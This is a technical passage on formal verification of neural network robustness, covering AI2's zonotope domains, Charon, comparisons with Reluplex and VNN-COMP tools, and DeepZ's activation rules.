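With four values in a block, the cuts are rarely this exact, because each case has three conditions and each condition usually involves many symbols. If the cut for "x1 is the largest" also keeps points where x2 is larger, AI2 still outputs x1 for those points, so the range it computes for the maximum may extend too low. The three joins that follow can then remove relations in the same way as for ReLU.

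A max-pooling block needs one case for every value that might be the largest, and AI2 can skip a case only when that case's part of the region is empty after the cut. In the convolutional network that Gehr and colleagues trained on MNIST, the first pooling layer reduces 24 × 24 × 8 values to 12 × 12 × 8. It therefore has 1,152 blocks of four values each, which gives up to 4,608 cases for a region around one image. The second pooling layer adds another 224 blocks.

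## Keeping several zonotopes instead of one

After cutting a shape at a ReLU, an analysis can carry the two parts into the next layer as separate zonotopes instead of joining them, and apply every later rule to each. A domain whose elements are sets of simpler shapes is called a powerset domain. Each set represents the union of its members, so a property holds for the whole set if it holds for each member.

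Keeping the zonotopes separate makes the choice of join irrelevant in the running example. The difference y2 − y1 is at least 0 on the positive part and at least 1 on the negative part. The neuron-by-neuron join lowered the bound to −1.

Keeping separate zonotopes doesn't tighten a loose cut, however. In the diamond example, s = e1 + e2 and t = e1 − e2 are both unstable, and a neuron in the next layer adds their ReLU outputs. With a join after each ReLU, the analysis gave an upper bound of 4 for this sum. Without joins, it ends with four zonotopes: (s, t), (s, 0), (0, t) and (0, 0). Since s + t = 2e1, the sum is at most 2 on all four, which is the true maximum. But the lower bound is −2, even though the sum of two ReLU outputs can't be negative. Shortening the symbols' intervals still cuts nothing off the diamond, so the first zonotope keeps points where s or t is negative.

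### The number of shapes

Each unstable neuron can double the number of zonotopes, so k of them can produce 2^k. Twenty can produce about a million, and 100 can produce more than 10^30. A max-pooling block with four values can multiply the number by four.

Many combinations of cases may be impossible. With two inputs, the 20 neurons of a first layer correspond to 20 lines across the input region, which divide it into at most 211 pieces. With 84 free pixels, however, 20 neurons can divide the region in all 2^20 ways. The analysis may also fail to rule out an impossible combination, because its cuts are approximate.

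AI2 therefore uses a bounded powerset domain, which keeps at most N shapes. These can be boxes, zonotopes or polyhedra. Zonotope64, for example, keeps up to 64 zonotopes. Whenever a set grows beyond the limit, AI2 replaces two of its members with their join and repeats this until the set is small enough. If an unstable ReLU splits all 64 zonotopes, AI2 makes 64 joins before processing the next neuron. Gehr and colleagues found that larger limits generally let AI2 prove more properties, and that the running time grew polynomially in N.

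### Joining the wrong pair

To choose which two shapes to join, AI2 draws the smallest box around each shape and picks the pair whose box centres are closest. This is quick to compute, and shapes that lie close together often have a small join.

But shapes with the same centre can differ in size and direction. The line segment from (−1, −1) to (1, 1) has the same centre as the one from (−1, 1) to (1, −1), so AI2 would join these two before any pair with different centres. Their smallest join is the whole square with corners at (±1, ±1).

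The rule also ignores the property that the analysis is trying to prove. Suppose the property is y2 ≥ y1, the limit is two, and the analysis has three boxes:

- P, with y1 in [0, 1] and y2 in [1, 2]
- Q, with y1 in [2, 3] and y2 in [3, 4]
- R, with y1 in [0, 1] and y2 in [7, 8]

The property holds on all three, but one pair has to be joined.

| Pair | Distance between centres | Join | Does y2 ≥ y1 hold? |
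|---|---|---|---|
| P and Q | 2.8 | y1 in [0, 3], y2 in [1, 4] | no, fails at (3, 1) |
| Q and R | 4.5 | y1 in [0, 3], y2 in [3, 8] | yes |
| P and R | 6.0 | y1 in [0, 1], y2 in [1, 8] | yes |

AI2's rule joins P and Q, the only pair whose join breaks the proof. In the last layer, a program could avoid this by checking each join against the property. In earlier layers, how much a join hurts the proof depends on all the weights that follow, so a better rule would need information from the rest of the network.

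### A property that two zonotopes prove

Anderson, Pailoor and colleagues (2019), in *Optimization and Abstraction*, give a small network that AI2 can certify with two zonotopes but not with one. Its inputs x1 and x2 lie between 0 and 1, and its hidden neurons compute

h1 = x1 − 3x2 + 1,
h2 = 3x2 + 1.

ReLU turns these into r1 and r2, and the two outputs are

A = r1 + 1.1r2 − 3,
B = −r1 + r2 + 1.2.

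The property is that B is larger than A for every input in the region. Subtracting gives

B − A = 4.2 − 2r1 − 0.1r2.

The true minimum is 0.1, at x1 = 1 and x2 = 0, where r1 = 2 and r2 = 1, so the property holds by a small margin.

For the zonotope analysis, write x1 = 0.5 + 0.5e1 and x2 = 0.5 + 0.5e2. Then

h1 = 0.5e1 − 1.5e2, with range [−2, 2],
h2 = 2.5 + 1.5e2, with range [1, 4].

Only the first neuron is unstable. On the positive part, h1 ≥ 0 requires e2 to be at most e1/3, so e2 lies in [−1, 1/3]. On the negative part, e2 lies in [−1/3, 1]. The last row of the table shows the result of joining the parts and giving neuron 1 a new symbol η.

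| | r1 | r2 | Minimum of B − A |
|---|---|---|---|
| Positive part | 0.5e1 − 1.5e2 | 2.5 + 1.5e2 | 0.1 |
| Negative part | 0 | 2.5 + 1.5e2 | 3.8 |
| One joined zonotope | 1 + η | 2.5 + 1.5e2 | −0.2 |

Both separate parts satisfy the property, and the first reaches the exact minimum. The joined zonotope fails because it loses the constraint that r1 can only be large when r2 is small.

Anderson and colleagues draw their joined zonotope and mark a point in it where both outputs equal 1.2, a tie that they count as a violation. The point corresponds to r1 = r2 = 2, which no input produces, because r1 reaches 2 only at x1 = 1 and x2 = 0, where r2 is 1.

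A more careful rule can prove this property with a single zonotope. DeepZ's rule for unstable neurons gives

r1 = 0.5 + 0.25e1 − 0.75e2 + 0.5η,

which keeps part of the connection to e2. The minimum of B − A is then 2.95 − 0.5 − 1.35 − 1 = 0.1. The example therefore shows a weakness of the join, and a better ReLU rule can remove the need for a second shape.

### How Charon chooses a domain

Anyone using AI2 has to choose the domain and the limit N by hand. Charon, the verifier that Anderson and colleagues built, makes this choice automatically and tries again on smaller regions when a proof fails. Swarat Chaudhuri worked on both systems. Given an input region and a label, Charon proceeds as follows:

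1. It searches the region for the input with the smallest margin, which is the score of the right label minus the highest score of any other label. The search uses projected gradient descent, an attack that moves the input downhill in small steps and keeps it inside the region. If the margin is zero or negative, Charon returns the input as a counterexample.
2. Otherwise a learned policy picks boxes or zonotopes and the number of shapes to keep, and Charon runs the analysis with that domain.
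3. If the analysis fails, the policy splits the region in two along one input, and Charon starts again on each half.

The policy uses only four quantities: the margin at the input that the search found, the size of the network's gradient at that input, the input's distance from the region's centre, and the region's average width. A small matrix of learned parameters turns these into the decisions. The policy splits either the widest input dimension or the one with the most influence on the right label's score, and it can cut anywhere from the region's centre to the input that the search found.

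Anderson and colleagues learned the parameters by Bayesian optimisation, a method for tuning a few numbers when each trial takes a lot of computation. They scored each trial set of parameters by how quickly Charon solved 12 properties of an aircraft collision-avoidance network. They then used the same policy on image classifiers.

The Charon paper illustrates the procedure on a network that computes XOR, with both inputs between 0.3 and 0.7. A zonotope analysis of the whole region fails, so Charon splits the first input at 0.5. Zonotopes are enough to verify the lower half but not the upper half, so Charon splits the upper half at 0.42 on the second input. It then verifies one of the resulting pieces with boxes and the other with zonotopes.

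The gradient search can miss a counterexample however small the region becomes, so this procedure might never stop. Anderson and colleagues prove that it always stops if Charon also reports inputs whose margin is at most some small positive number δ. They assume that each split shrinks the region by at least a fixed factor, and that the output shape shrinks in proportion to the region. They call the resulting procedure δ-complete, meaning that if Charon doesn't certify a property, it returns an input that violates the property or comes within δ of doing so. Charon may therefore fail to certify a few true properties, but only ones that some input comes within δ of violating.

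### Charon against AI2 and complete verifiers

Anderson and colleagues tested Charon in 2019 on 602 robustness problems for seven networks trained on MNIST and CIFAR-10. One network was convolutional, and the others had 3 to 9 layers of 100 or 200 neurons. The robustness regions let bright pixels become brighter, as in the AI2 experiments. Each tool had 1,000 seconds of processor time per problem. ReluVal and Reluplex couldn't handle the convolutional network, so the comparison with them covers 585 problems.

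| Compared tool | Problems | Charon's result |
|---|---|---|
| AI2, one zonotope | 602 | solved 84.7% more |
| AI2, up to 64 zonotopes | 602 | solved 59.7% more |
| ReluVal | 585 | solved 2.6 times as many |
| Reluplex | 585 | solved 16.6 times as many |

On problems that both tools solved, Charon was 6.15 times as fast as AI2 with 64 zonotopes, but only 1.12 times as fast as AI2 with one. With 64 zonotopes, AI2 ran out of time on every problem for the convolutional network.

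Charon's lead over AI2 is partly due to the comparison counting counterexamples as solutions, since AI2 cannot produce them. Charon found counterexamples for 123 of the 585 problems, while Reluplex found one and ReluVal none. Anderson and colleagues also had no access to the original AI2, so they reimplemented it from its published description.

ReluVal also splits the input region, but it uses a hand-written rule and doesn't search for counterexamples. On the problems where the property holds, it solved 35% to 70% as many as Charon. Anderson and colleagues take this as evidence that learning the policy helps. The evidence is weak because ReluVal also uses a different domain, which replaces the end points of intervals with linear expressions in the inputs. Testing Charon with a fixed policy would have isolated the effect of learning.

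### Splitting inputs or splitting neurons

In Charon's example network, the unstable neuron changes sign along the slanted line x1 − 3x2 + 1 = 0, which runs from (0, 1/3) to (1, 2/3) across the input square. A cut at the neuron follows this line, but a cut along one input can only be horizontal or vertical, so whether it works depends on where it falls. Splitting x2 at 1/3 works even with the coarse join, because the minimum of B − A is 0.1 below 1/3, where the neuron is stable, and the analysis gives at least 1.8 above 1/3. Splitting at the midpoint narrowly fails, because the analysis gives −0.05 for the lower half.

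An input split restarts the analysis on a smaller region, which can tighten the bounds in every layer. It also works for any activation function, as *Incremental Verification of Neural Networks* (2023) points out, whereas splitting at sigmoid neurons improves precision but never makes the method complete. The drawback is that the number of regions grows exponentially with the input dimension, which also makes Moore's interval splitting impractical for images. Neuron splits avoid this dependence on input dimension, and once every ReLU is fixed as active or inactive, the network is a single affine function. A network with n ReLUs has up to 2^n such cases, so verifiers recompute the bounds after each split and skip neurons that have become stable, as *Learning to Split* (2025) describes. AI2 makes all its neuron splits during one pass through the network and merges the extra shapes, while these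 verifiers keep the cases separate and analyse them one after another.

*Branch and Bound for Piecewise Linear Neural Network Verification* (2019) compares splitting the inputs with splitting at neurons. On 188 properties of collision-avoidance networks with five inputs, its best method split the inputs and solved 98.4% within an hour, while Reluplex, which splits at neurons, solved 79.3% in two hours. Better bounds explain much of that gap, since a simpler input-splitting method did only slightly better than a neuron-splitting one that used the same bounds. On MNIST classifiers with 784 inputs, input splitting solved few properties and a neuron-splitting method did best overall. The number of inputs isn't the only factor, since input splitting did worst on small networks with at most 25 inputs and strongly correlated neurons.

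Recent zonotope verifiers combine input splitting with neuron splitting. *Out of the Shadows* (Koller, Ladner and Althoff, 2025) presents one that shares Charon's basic loop of analysis, counterexample search and splitting. At each step it splits whichever input or unstable neuron contributes most to the size of the output zonotope, according to a gradient estimate. It also uses the property being verified, which AI2's merging rule ignores. It turns the condition for a violation into a constraint on the noise symbols, and because the input region uses the same symbols, it can discard inputs that cannot violate the property. On collision-avoidance networks, this cut the average number of subproblems from 1,611 to 652. The tool solved 99.5% of these problems, compared with 100% for the best tool in the 2024 neural network verification competition. On one of the image benchmarks, it solved 81.1%,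 compared with 87.8%.

A single object can also store all 2^k cases. *Hybrid Zonotopes Exactly Represent ReLU Neural Networks* (2023) adds one symbol per ReLU, limited to the values −1 and 1, to choose between its two cases. A network with 1,800 ReLUs needs 1,800 of these symbols, 7,200 ordinary ones and 5,400 constraints. The description is exact and grows only in proportion to the number of ReLUs, but checking a property on it may still require a search through the combinations of cases. Koller and colleagues count hybrid zonotopes among the representations that require too much computation for large networks.

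## What AI2 certified, and what it failed to certify

In 2018 Gehr and colleagues tested AI2 on the handwritten digits of MNIST and the colour photographs of CIFAR-10. They trained eight networks on each dataset, picked ten images from each, and tried to prove that a network gives an image the same label when its bright pixels get brighter.

### Networks and regions

Seven of the eight networks for each dataset are fully connected. The smallest, written 3 × 20, has three layers of 20 neurons. The others are 6 × 20, 3 × 50, 3 × 100, 6 × 100, 6 × 200 and 9 × 200. The eighth network is convolutional, with two convolutional layers and a max-pooling layer, then the same again, and then three fully connected layers. The figure of 53,000 neurons is for the CIFAR version of this network. The MNIST version has fewer filters, and its layers have about 14,000 outputs in total.

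Gehr and colleagues write that every network reached a test accuracy of at least 90%. That is routine on MNIST but hard to believe for the fully connected CIFAR networks, since such networks usually get little more than half of the CIFAR-10 test images right. The proofs don't depend on accuracy, but it is unclear how accurate the certified CIFAR networks were.

The robustness regions are the brightening regions described earlier, in which only pixels with an intensity of at least 1 − δ can change. These pixels can change independently, so the regions include images in which light falls on only one part, for example because of a shadow. The values of δ were 0.001, 0.005, 0.025, 0.045, 0.065 and 0.085, which gives 60 properties for each network.

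These 60 properties come from only ten images, with six nested regions around each. A proof for the 0.085 region therefore also covers the five smaller ones, and a misclassified input in the 0.025 region is also in every larger one.

The regions are also small. No pixel gets darker, and none rises by more than δ. In the picture of the 8, only 84 of the 784 pixels can change even at the largest bound. The regions for δ = 0.001 may contain only the original image. Both datasets store intensities as whole numbers from 0 to 255. If Gehr and colleagues divided these by 255, as is usual, the highest value below 1 is 254/255, or about 0.996. Only pixels already at 1 would reach the threshold of 0.999, and they can't get brighter. One ordinary run of the network would then be enough to check each of the ten properties at this bound. At δ = 0.005, only pixels with the value 254 could change, and only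 to 255.

A single zonotope can also describe the region in which every pixel may change in value by up to a fixed amount, which is the more common test. Gehr and colleagues note this and say that sets of zonotopes can cover rotations and shifts, but they report no experiments on any of these.

### What boxes and zonotopes proved

On the 9 × 200 networks, the largest fully connected ones, the number of properties proved out of 60 was:

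| Dataset | Box | One zonotope |
|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 11 | 43 |
| CIFAR-10 | 25 | 35 |

On MNIST, boxes proved nothing for any bound above 0.005. If the regions at 0.001 are single images, up to ten of the 11 box proofs are trivial. These weak results fit the way boxes widen with network depth. A single zonotope proved every property at the two smallest bounds and 23 of the 40 at the other four.

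Keeping up to 64 zonotopes raised the MNIST total by only two, to 45. Gehr and colleagues also write that 64 zonotopes proved more than a single zonotope did at each of the four larger bounds. These results don't quite agree, since the second would require at least four additional proofs. On CIFAR, 64 zonotopes helped at every bound where a single zonotope left something unproved, except 0.085.

The results on the convolutional networks are similar. For MNIST, boxes proved no property at δ = 0.025 or above, while one zonotope proved eight of the ten at both 0.025 and 0.045. At 0.085, AI2 still proved at least one property on each of the two convolutional networks. Checking a property took at most 1.5 minutes for MNIST and at most an hour for CIFAR. The published results for these networks cover only boxes and single zonotopes, perhaps because larger sets took too long, as they did in Anderson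 and colleagues' reimplementation.

Zonotopes had a smaller advantage on CIFAR, and boxes proved just as much as zonotopes on the convolutional network at 0.065 and 0.085. The choice of region may explain this. The strokes of a digit are nearly white, so many pixels are free to change, but a photograph may contain few values close to the maximum. With hardly any free pixels, a zonotope has few relations to keep, and boxes do almost as well. This is a guess, because Gehr and colleagues don't say how many pixels were free in each image.

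AI2 proved fewer properties as δ grew. Gehr and colleagues expected this because a larger region is more likely to contain an adversarial example, which makes the property false. But a larger region also makes more neurons unstable, and AI2 loses precision at each of them. They could have separated the two causes, at least in part, by attacking the networks at every unproved property, since each successful attack would have shown a property to be false, but they did not report such a test. Charon's gradient search later found many counterexamples in brightening regions on other networks, so some of the properties AI2 failed to prove were probably false.

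AI2 ran on a server with two processors and 512 GB of memory. With one zonotope, it analyzed a property of any fully connected MNIST network in less than 10 seconds on average. With larger sets of zonotopes, it took up to a few minutes. Gehr and colleagues left polyhedra out of the results because the analysis took several days even on the smallest networks, which have 60 neurons.

### The comparison with Reluplex

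Reluplex was the leading complete verifier at the time. It extends the simplex method, a standard algorithm for problems with linear constraints, and it searches for a counterexample in these steps:

1. It gives every ReLU neuron two variables, one for the input and one for the output. At first it ignores the link between them and looks for values that satisfy the weights, the region and the negated property.
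2. If some neuron's output isn't the ReLU of its input, Reluplex changes one of the two variables to match and then repairs the linear constraints that this breaks.
3. If the same neuron keeps causing mismatches, Reluplex splits the problem into one case where the neuron's input is negative and one where it isn't, and searches both.

If all the neurons match, the values describe a real counterexample. If no case has a solution, the property holds. In the running example, splitting on the unstable neuron gives the same two cases as the hand calculation.

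Reluplex takes much longer on a larger network because each simplex step has more variables to handle and there are more neurons to split on. It is designed to avoid most of these splits.

Gehr and colleagues ran AI2 and Reluplex on all seven fully connected MNIST networks, with a limit of one hour per property. Reluplex did not support convolutional networks. On networks with at most 600 neurons, Reluplex usually finished within a few minutes, and the two systems proved roughly the same properties. AI2 proved slightly more on the smaller networks because Reluplex crashed on some properties.

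This agreement is the study's best evidence that AI2 was precise, because Reluplex is complete and, apart from crashes and timeouts, would have proved any true property that AI2 missed. But the agreement may not extend to larger regions, where Yang and colleagues found plain zonotopes much less precise than symbolic propagation.

On the two largest networks, AI2 with 64 zonotopes proved far more than Reluplex:

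| Network | AI2, up to 64 zonotopes | Reluplex |
|---|---|---|
| 6 × 200 | 57 of 60 | 3 of 60 |
| 9 × 200 | 45 of 60 | 0 of 60 |

At most three of the properties on the 6 × 200 network can be false, so AI2 missed at most three proofs there because of imprecision. Reluplex refuted some of the 15 unproved properties of the 9 × 200 network with counterexamples, but Gehr and colleagues don't say how many, so it is less clear how many proofs AI2 missed on that network.

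The table counts only proofs, which favours AI2 because it leaves out the counterexamples Reluplex found. The published running times also favour AI2. They are averaged over all runs, so a run in which AI2 gave up after ten seconds counts the same as a proof in ten seconds. Charon's comparison with AI2 was biased against AI2.

Reluplex's score of zero on the 9 × 200 network is also hard to reconcile with the idea that the regions at δ = 0.001 are single images. One run of the network is enough to check a single image, so any complete method should be able to do it. Either the images were scaled in some unusual way, or Reluplex timed out or crashed on trivial problems. If it timed out or crashed, the comparison reflects its implementation as well as the difficulty of the task.

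Gehr and colleagues also gave Reluplex unlimited time on properties that AI2 had already proved for the large networks, and it often needed more than 24 hours. Because the test included only those properties, it doesn't show how the two systems compare on properties that AI2 failed to prove.

### Comparing defences

Gehr and colleagues also wanted AI2 to measure how well defences against attacks work. They retrained the convolutional MNIST network with each of three published defences. GSS adds a term to the training loss that penalises errors on FGSM images. Ensemble does the same with images from attacks on other networks. MMSTV trains on images altered by projected gradient descent, a multi-step version of FGSM.

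For each of 20 random images, the AI2 paper computed the direction in which FGSM would change the image for a given network. The robustness region was the line from the original image to a point δ steps along that direction. The paper used a six-step binary search to find the largest δ for which AI2 could prove the line robust with one zonotope.

| Network | Average verified δ |
|---|---|
| Undefended | 0.026 |
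| GSS | 0.031 |
| Ensemble | 0.042 |
| MMSTV | 0.209 |

The MMSTV network had the largest verified bound for each of the 20 images. The undefended network read the picture of a 0 as a 9 at ε = 0.3, but AI2 proved that no FGSM change up to that strength can fool the MMSTV network on the same picture.

The choice of images is unlikely to explain such a consistent result, although only one trained network was tested for each defence. The difference between GSS and no defence is much less certain. If the search began with the range from 0 to 1, six halvings would locate δ only to within about 0.016, three times the gap between the two averages.

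The larger problem is that each certified region is a line containing only the images FGSM would produce from that network and that starting image. An attack that takes several steps can leave the line after the first step and reach images the certificate doesn't cover. A network could be robust along every such line and still be easy to fool with a different attack. The study therefore supports only the narrow claim that MMSTV protects against FGSM.

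A line is also easy to analyse. It has one dimension, so splitting it into 1,000 short pieces takes only 1,000 runs. A careful analysis could have come close to the true limit for each network, which would have shown how much of the gap between the defences came from robustness and how much from some networks being easier to analyse. A single zonotope for the whole line can't separate these two effects.

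### What complete verifiers can do now

Complete verifiers have improved a great deal since Reluplex. *Automated machine learning for neural network verification* (König, 2025) compared eight of them on 79 image classifiers from the literature, using 100 images per network. It left out Reluplex because Marabou, its successor, had replaced it. Each pixel's value could change by up to 0.012 in either direction, and the tools ran with their default settings.

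In a comparison of verifiers from around 2022, the three that use graphics processors settled 2,308 of 2,500 properties between them on MNIST networks with ReLU and no pooling. The five that run on ordinary processors settled 1,913 between them. Max pooling was much harder. The graphics-processor verifiers settled 128 of 400 properties on MNIST networks with pooling, and 64 of 100 on the one CIFAR network with pooling. All 64 were counterexamples, so no tool proved any property of that CIFAR network. AI2's convolutional networks also use max pooling, although its brightening regions are far smaller.

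König also criticises the field for testing methods on a few benchmarks that the methods' own developers created. AI2's 2018 evaluation fits that description. An annual competition, set up partly to fix this, has run since 2020. Its organisers run all the tools on rented machines of equal cost. Tools earn 10 points for a correct proof or counterexample and lose 150 for a wrong answer.

The closest match to AI2's 9 × 200 network is a benchmark of nine networks with seven layers of 250 neurons, trained on MNIST, CIFAR-10 or SVHN, a set of photographed house numbers. Some had ordinary training and others had training meant to make them easier to verify. Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues (2025), in *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*, report these results for its 180 properties:

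| Tool | Proved | Refuted | Unsolved |
|---|---|---|---|
| α,β-CROWN | 22 | 131 | 27 |
| NeuralSAT | 21 | 131 | 28 |
| PyRAT | 20 | 128 | 32 |
| CORA | 19 | 124 | 37 |
| NNV | 19 | 57 | 104 |
| nnenum | 19 | 4 | 157 |

The winner, α,β-CROWN, keeps linear lower and upper bounds for every neuron and splits unstable neurons when the bounds are too loose. PyRAT and CORA use zonotopes. All six tools proved nearly the same number of properties, so the ranking depended almost entirely on how many counterexamples they found. At least 131 of the 180 properties were false, so a tool that proved only 19 properties may have missed few true ones. The AI2 study doesn't include a count of false properties. Its results can't be compared directly with the competition's, which used different networks and regions.

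The aircraft collision-avoidance networks that Reluplex was built for are now easy to verify. The 186 properties cover 45 networks with 300 neurons each. The original checks took from seconds to days, and some never finished. In 2025, three tools solved all 186 with a limit of 116 seconds per property, and the two zonotope tools solved 185 and 183.

Verifiers can handle much larger networks if the input regions are small enough. One benchmark uses VGG-16, an image classifier with 138 million parameters and max pooling. The benchmark's 18 properties allow changes to anywhere from a single pixel to all 150,528 input values. α,β-CROWN solved all 18, and PyRAT solved 14.

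Unstable neurons remain the main obstacle. Another benchmark takes problems from earlier competitions, some of them on fully connected MNIST networks, and rewrites the networks so that stable neurons become unstable while each network still computes the same function. α,β-CROWN solved 78% of the rewritten problems, and the next best tool solved 35%.

A method that is sound in theory can also be implemented incorrectly. One 2025 benchmark consists of 50 false properties whose counterexamples are hard to find. NeuralSAT reported 12 of them as proved, and CORA reported 18. The organisers penalised these answers only under the scoring that allowed a small numerical tolerance, so rounding may explain part of the problem. α,β-CROWN found all 50 counterexamples, but the team behind it also designed the benchmark.

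*The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, by Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026), describes tighter rules for counterexamples. An input must now lie exactly inside the region, and a violation that appears only within a tolerance of 0.0001 can't overturn another tool's proof. In 2026, α,β-CROWN ranked first again, Vibecheck second and PyRAT third. A team at Stony Brook University created Vibecheck in two months with Claude Code, an AI programming tool. Vibecheck combines zonotopes with linear bounds, star sets and splitting. Agate, which splits the inputs and bounds each part with plain intervals, came last of 13, partly because of a bug in how it reported counterexamples.

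Complete verification can still be slow, even for networks trained to be easy to certify. Ladner and colleagues include a benchmark built from six such convolutional networks. In preliminary tests with 10,000 properties per network, α,β-CROWN timed out after 1,000 seconds on 2,994 of the 60,000 properties. The worst case was a wide CIFAR-10 network with pixel changes of up to 2/255, where 14.3% of properties remained undecided.

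## DeepZ: a direct zonotope rule for activation functions

Singh and colleagues published DeepZ later in 2018. For each unstable neuron, it replaces AI2's cut and join with one new linear expression that covers every value the ReLU can produce. It has similar rules for sigmoid and tanh, which AI2 can't analyse.

### A parallelogram around the ReLU

Let x be the value of an unstable neuron before ReLU, with range [l, u] and l < 0 < u, and let y = max(0, x). The zonotope contains a linear expression for x. DeepZ represents y as a multiple of that expression, plus a constant, plus a multiple of a new noise symbol η. Plotted against x, the result fills a parallelogram with vertical sides at x = l and x = u and two other sides of some slope s.

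To find the best slope, fix s between 0 and 1 and look at the gap y − sx. For negative x the gap is −sx, and for positive x it is (1 − s)x. It is smallest at x = 0, where it is 0, and largest at one of the two ends. The ReLU therefore lies between the lines y = sx and y = sx + h, where

h = max(−sl, (1 − s)u).

The parallelogram has area h(u − l), so the smallest area comes from the smallest h. As s grows, −sl rises and (1 − s)u falls, so the larger of the two is smallest where they are equal. Solving −sl = (1 − s)u gives

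s = u/(u − l) and h = −ul/(u − l).

Slopes below 0 or above 1 only make the strip taller. The rule follows by putting the centre line halfway up the strip:

y = s·x + m + m·η, where m = h/2 = −ul/(2(u − l)).

For a neuron with range [−2, 2], this gives y = 0.5x + 0.5 + 0.5η. The upper side of the parallelogram joins (−2, 0) to (2, 2), and the lower side passes through the origin.

The smallest convex shape around the ReLU's graph is the triangle with corners (l, 0), (0, 0) and (u, u). Its area is −ul/2, half that of DeepZ's parallelogram. For the range [−2, 2], the triangle has area 2, the parallelogram 4, and the rectangle that a box analysis uses 8.

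A smaller area doesn't always mean a narrower range, though. DeepZ's expression for y can go as low as ul/(u − l), which is −1 in this example, although a ReLU never returns a negative number. The box rule gives the exact range [0, 2]. DeepZ's wider range is the tradeoff for keeping half of the neuron's dependence on the shared noise symbols, whereas the box rule discards that dependence entirely.

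Singh and colleagues prove that this choice has the smallest area among all rules that change only the expression for y. They also considered minimising the volume of the whole output zonotope, but rejected this because it takes too much computation and can't treat neurons separately. Their rule takes time proportional to the number of noise symbols. In a layer of 200 neurons, AI2's cut and join handles about 200 times as many coefficients for each unstable ReLU. DeepZ can also process all the neurons in a layer in parallel, because no neuron's rule depends on another's result.

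### Sigmoid and tanh

Sigmoid and tanh are both S-shaped. They are steepest at 0 and flatten out on either side, so over a range [l, u] the slope is lowest at one of the two ends. DeepZ uses this lowest slope,

s = min(f′(l), f′(u)),

where f is the activation function and f′ its slope. The curve rises at least this fast everywhere in the range. It therefore stays above a line of slope s drawn from its left end, and below a line of slope s drawn back from its right end:

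f(l) + s(x − l) ≤ f(x) ≤ f(u) − s(u − x).

Taking the line halfway between these two, and half the distance between them, gives

y = s·x + m1 + m2·η,
m1 = ½(f(u) + f(l) − s(u + l)),
m2 = ½(f(u) − f(l) − s(u − l)).

The formula for m2 in the paper lacks the outer brackets, so the half applies only to f(u). For a sigmoid with inputs in [−2, 2], s is 0.105 and the correct m2 is 0.171. The lower edge of the strip at x = −2 is then 0.119, which is exactly the sigmoid's value there. The printed formula gives an m2 of −0.099, which puts the lower edge at 0.191. This is above the sigmoid's value, so an analyser that followed the printed formula would be unsound.

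The rule has the smallest area only among parallelograms whose output range is exactly [f(l), f(u)]. This restriction can make the approximation much looser on wide input ranges. For inputs in [−5, 5], the sigmoid's slope at the ends is 0.0066, so the rule loses almost all of the output's dependence on the input, and the parallelogram is 0.92 tall at each input. A parallelogram of slope 0.1 centred on the curve would also contain it and be only 0.36 tall, but it would include outputs up to 1.18, while a sigmoid's outputs are always below 1.

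A zonotope can't represent a sigmoid or tanh neuron exactly unless the neuron's input range is a single point. DeepZ therefore adds a symbol for nearly every one of these neurons, and its running time barely depends on the size of the region.

### The running example

Before ReLU, the two neurons in the running example are

v1 = 0.5e1 + e2 − 0.5e3, with range [−2, 2],
v2 = 2 + 0.5e1 + 0.5e3, with range [1, 3].

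Only the first is unstable. DeepZ replaces it with 0.5v1 + 0.5 + 0.5η, so

y1 = 0.5 + 0.25e1 + 0.5e2 − 0.25e3 + 0.5η,
y2 = 2 + 0.5e1 + 0.5e3,
y2 − y1 = 1.5 + 0.25e1 − 0.5e2 + 0.75e3 − 0.5η.

The absolute coefficients add up to 2, so the lower bound on y2 − y1 is −0.5 and the proof fails. The true minimum is 0.

Choosing a different slope doesn't help. With slope s, the strip has height h = max(2s, 2(1 − s)), and the lower bound is 1 − s − h.

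| Slope | 0 | 0.25 | 0.5 | 0.75 | 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lower bound on y2 − y1 | −1 | −0.75 | −0.5 | −1.25 | −2 |

The slope with the smallest area is also the best one for this property, and it still falls short.

The spurious counterexample comes from the input (1, 1), where v1 = 1 and v2 = 1. The real outputs are (1, 1), a tie that counts as label 2. But at v1 = 1 the parallelogram allows any y1 from 0.5 to 1.5, and at 1.5 label 1 wins. Replacing the parallelogram with the triangle wouldn't remove this point, because the two shapes have the same upper side. Any analysis that encloses this ReLU in a convex shape separately from the other neuron therefore fails on this example.

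The joined shape that Gehr and colleagues draw has no such point, because y1 equals v1 everywhere in it. The neuron-by-neuron join, however, gives −1, which is worse than DeepZ's −0.5.

The slack in DeepZ's strip also varies with x. Above the ReLU it is (1 − s)(u − x) for positive x, which is zero at x = u. In Anderson and colleagues' example, the output difference is smallest where the unstable neuron reaches its upper bound, and DeepZ finds the true minimum of 0.1. In the running example, the ties lie along an edge where v1 runs from 1 to 2, and the strip is loose everywhere on that edge except at the end.

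### Against AI2 and Fast-Lin

Singh and colleagues compared DeepZ with AI2 on a fully connected MNIST network with 610 units, the size of AI2's 6 × 100 network plus ten outputs. They took the first 100 test images and let all 784 pixels change by up to ε in either direction, with ε between 0.005 and 0.03. AI2's brightening regions do not let every pixel vary. DeepZ was clearly more precise than AI2 and also faster. This is much better evidence about ordinary networks than the running example, where the result depended on a convenient join.

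The comparison also included Fast-Lin, which Tsui-Wei Weng and colleagues introduced in *Towards Fast Computation of Certified Robustness for ReLU Networks* (2018). Fast-Lin doesn't use zonotopes. It looks for two linear functions of the input that enclose the network's output,

A_L·x + b_L ≤ N(x) ≤ A_U·x + b_U,

and then finds the lowest and highest values of these functions over the region. It gets them by putting each unstable ReLU between two parallel lines and substituting these lines backwards through the layers. The work for each layer is similar to the matrix products in an ordinary run of the network. Weng and colleagues report bounds of similar quality to those from linear programming, at least a hundred times faster.

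DeepZ and Fast-Lin proved the same share of properties because Fast-Lin's two lines are the upper and lower sides of DeepZ's parallelogram. Suppose an unstable neuron enters the final difference with coefficient a, once all the paths through later layers are added up. To find the minimum, DeepZ sets that neuron's new symbol η to its worst value. This is −1 if a is positive, which puts the neuron on its lower line, and 1 if a is negative, which puts it on its upper line. Fast-Lin substitutes the same line in each case, so it gets the same minimum. In the running example, the upper line gives y1 ≤ 0.5v1 + 1, and the smallest value of v2 − 0.5v1 − 1 over the hexagon is again −0.5. *Fast Training of Provably Robust Neural Networks by SingleProp* (2021) places both methods in one "linear bounding framework", which usually gives tighter bounds than boxes.

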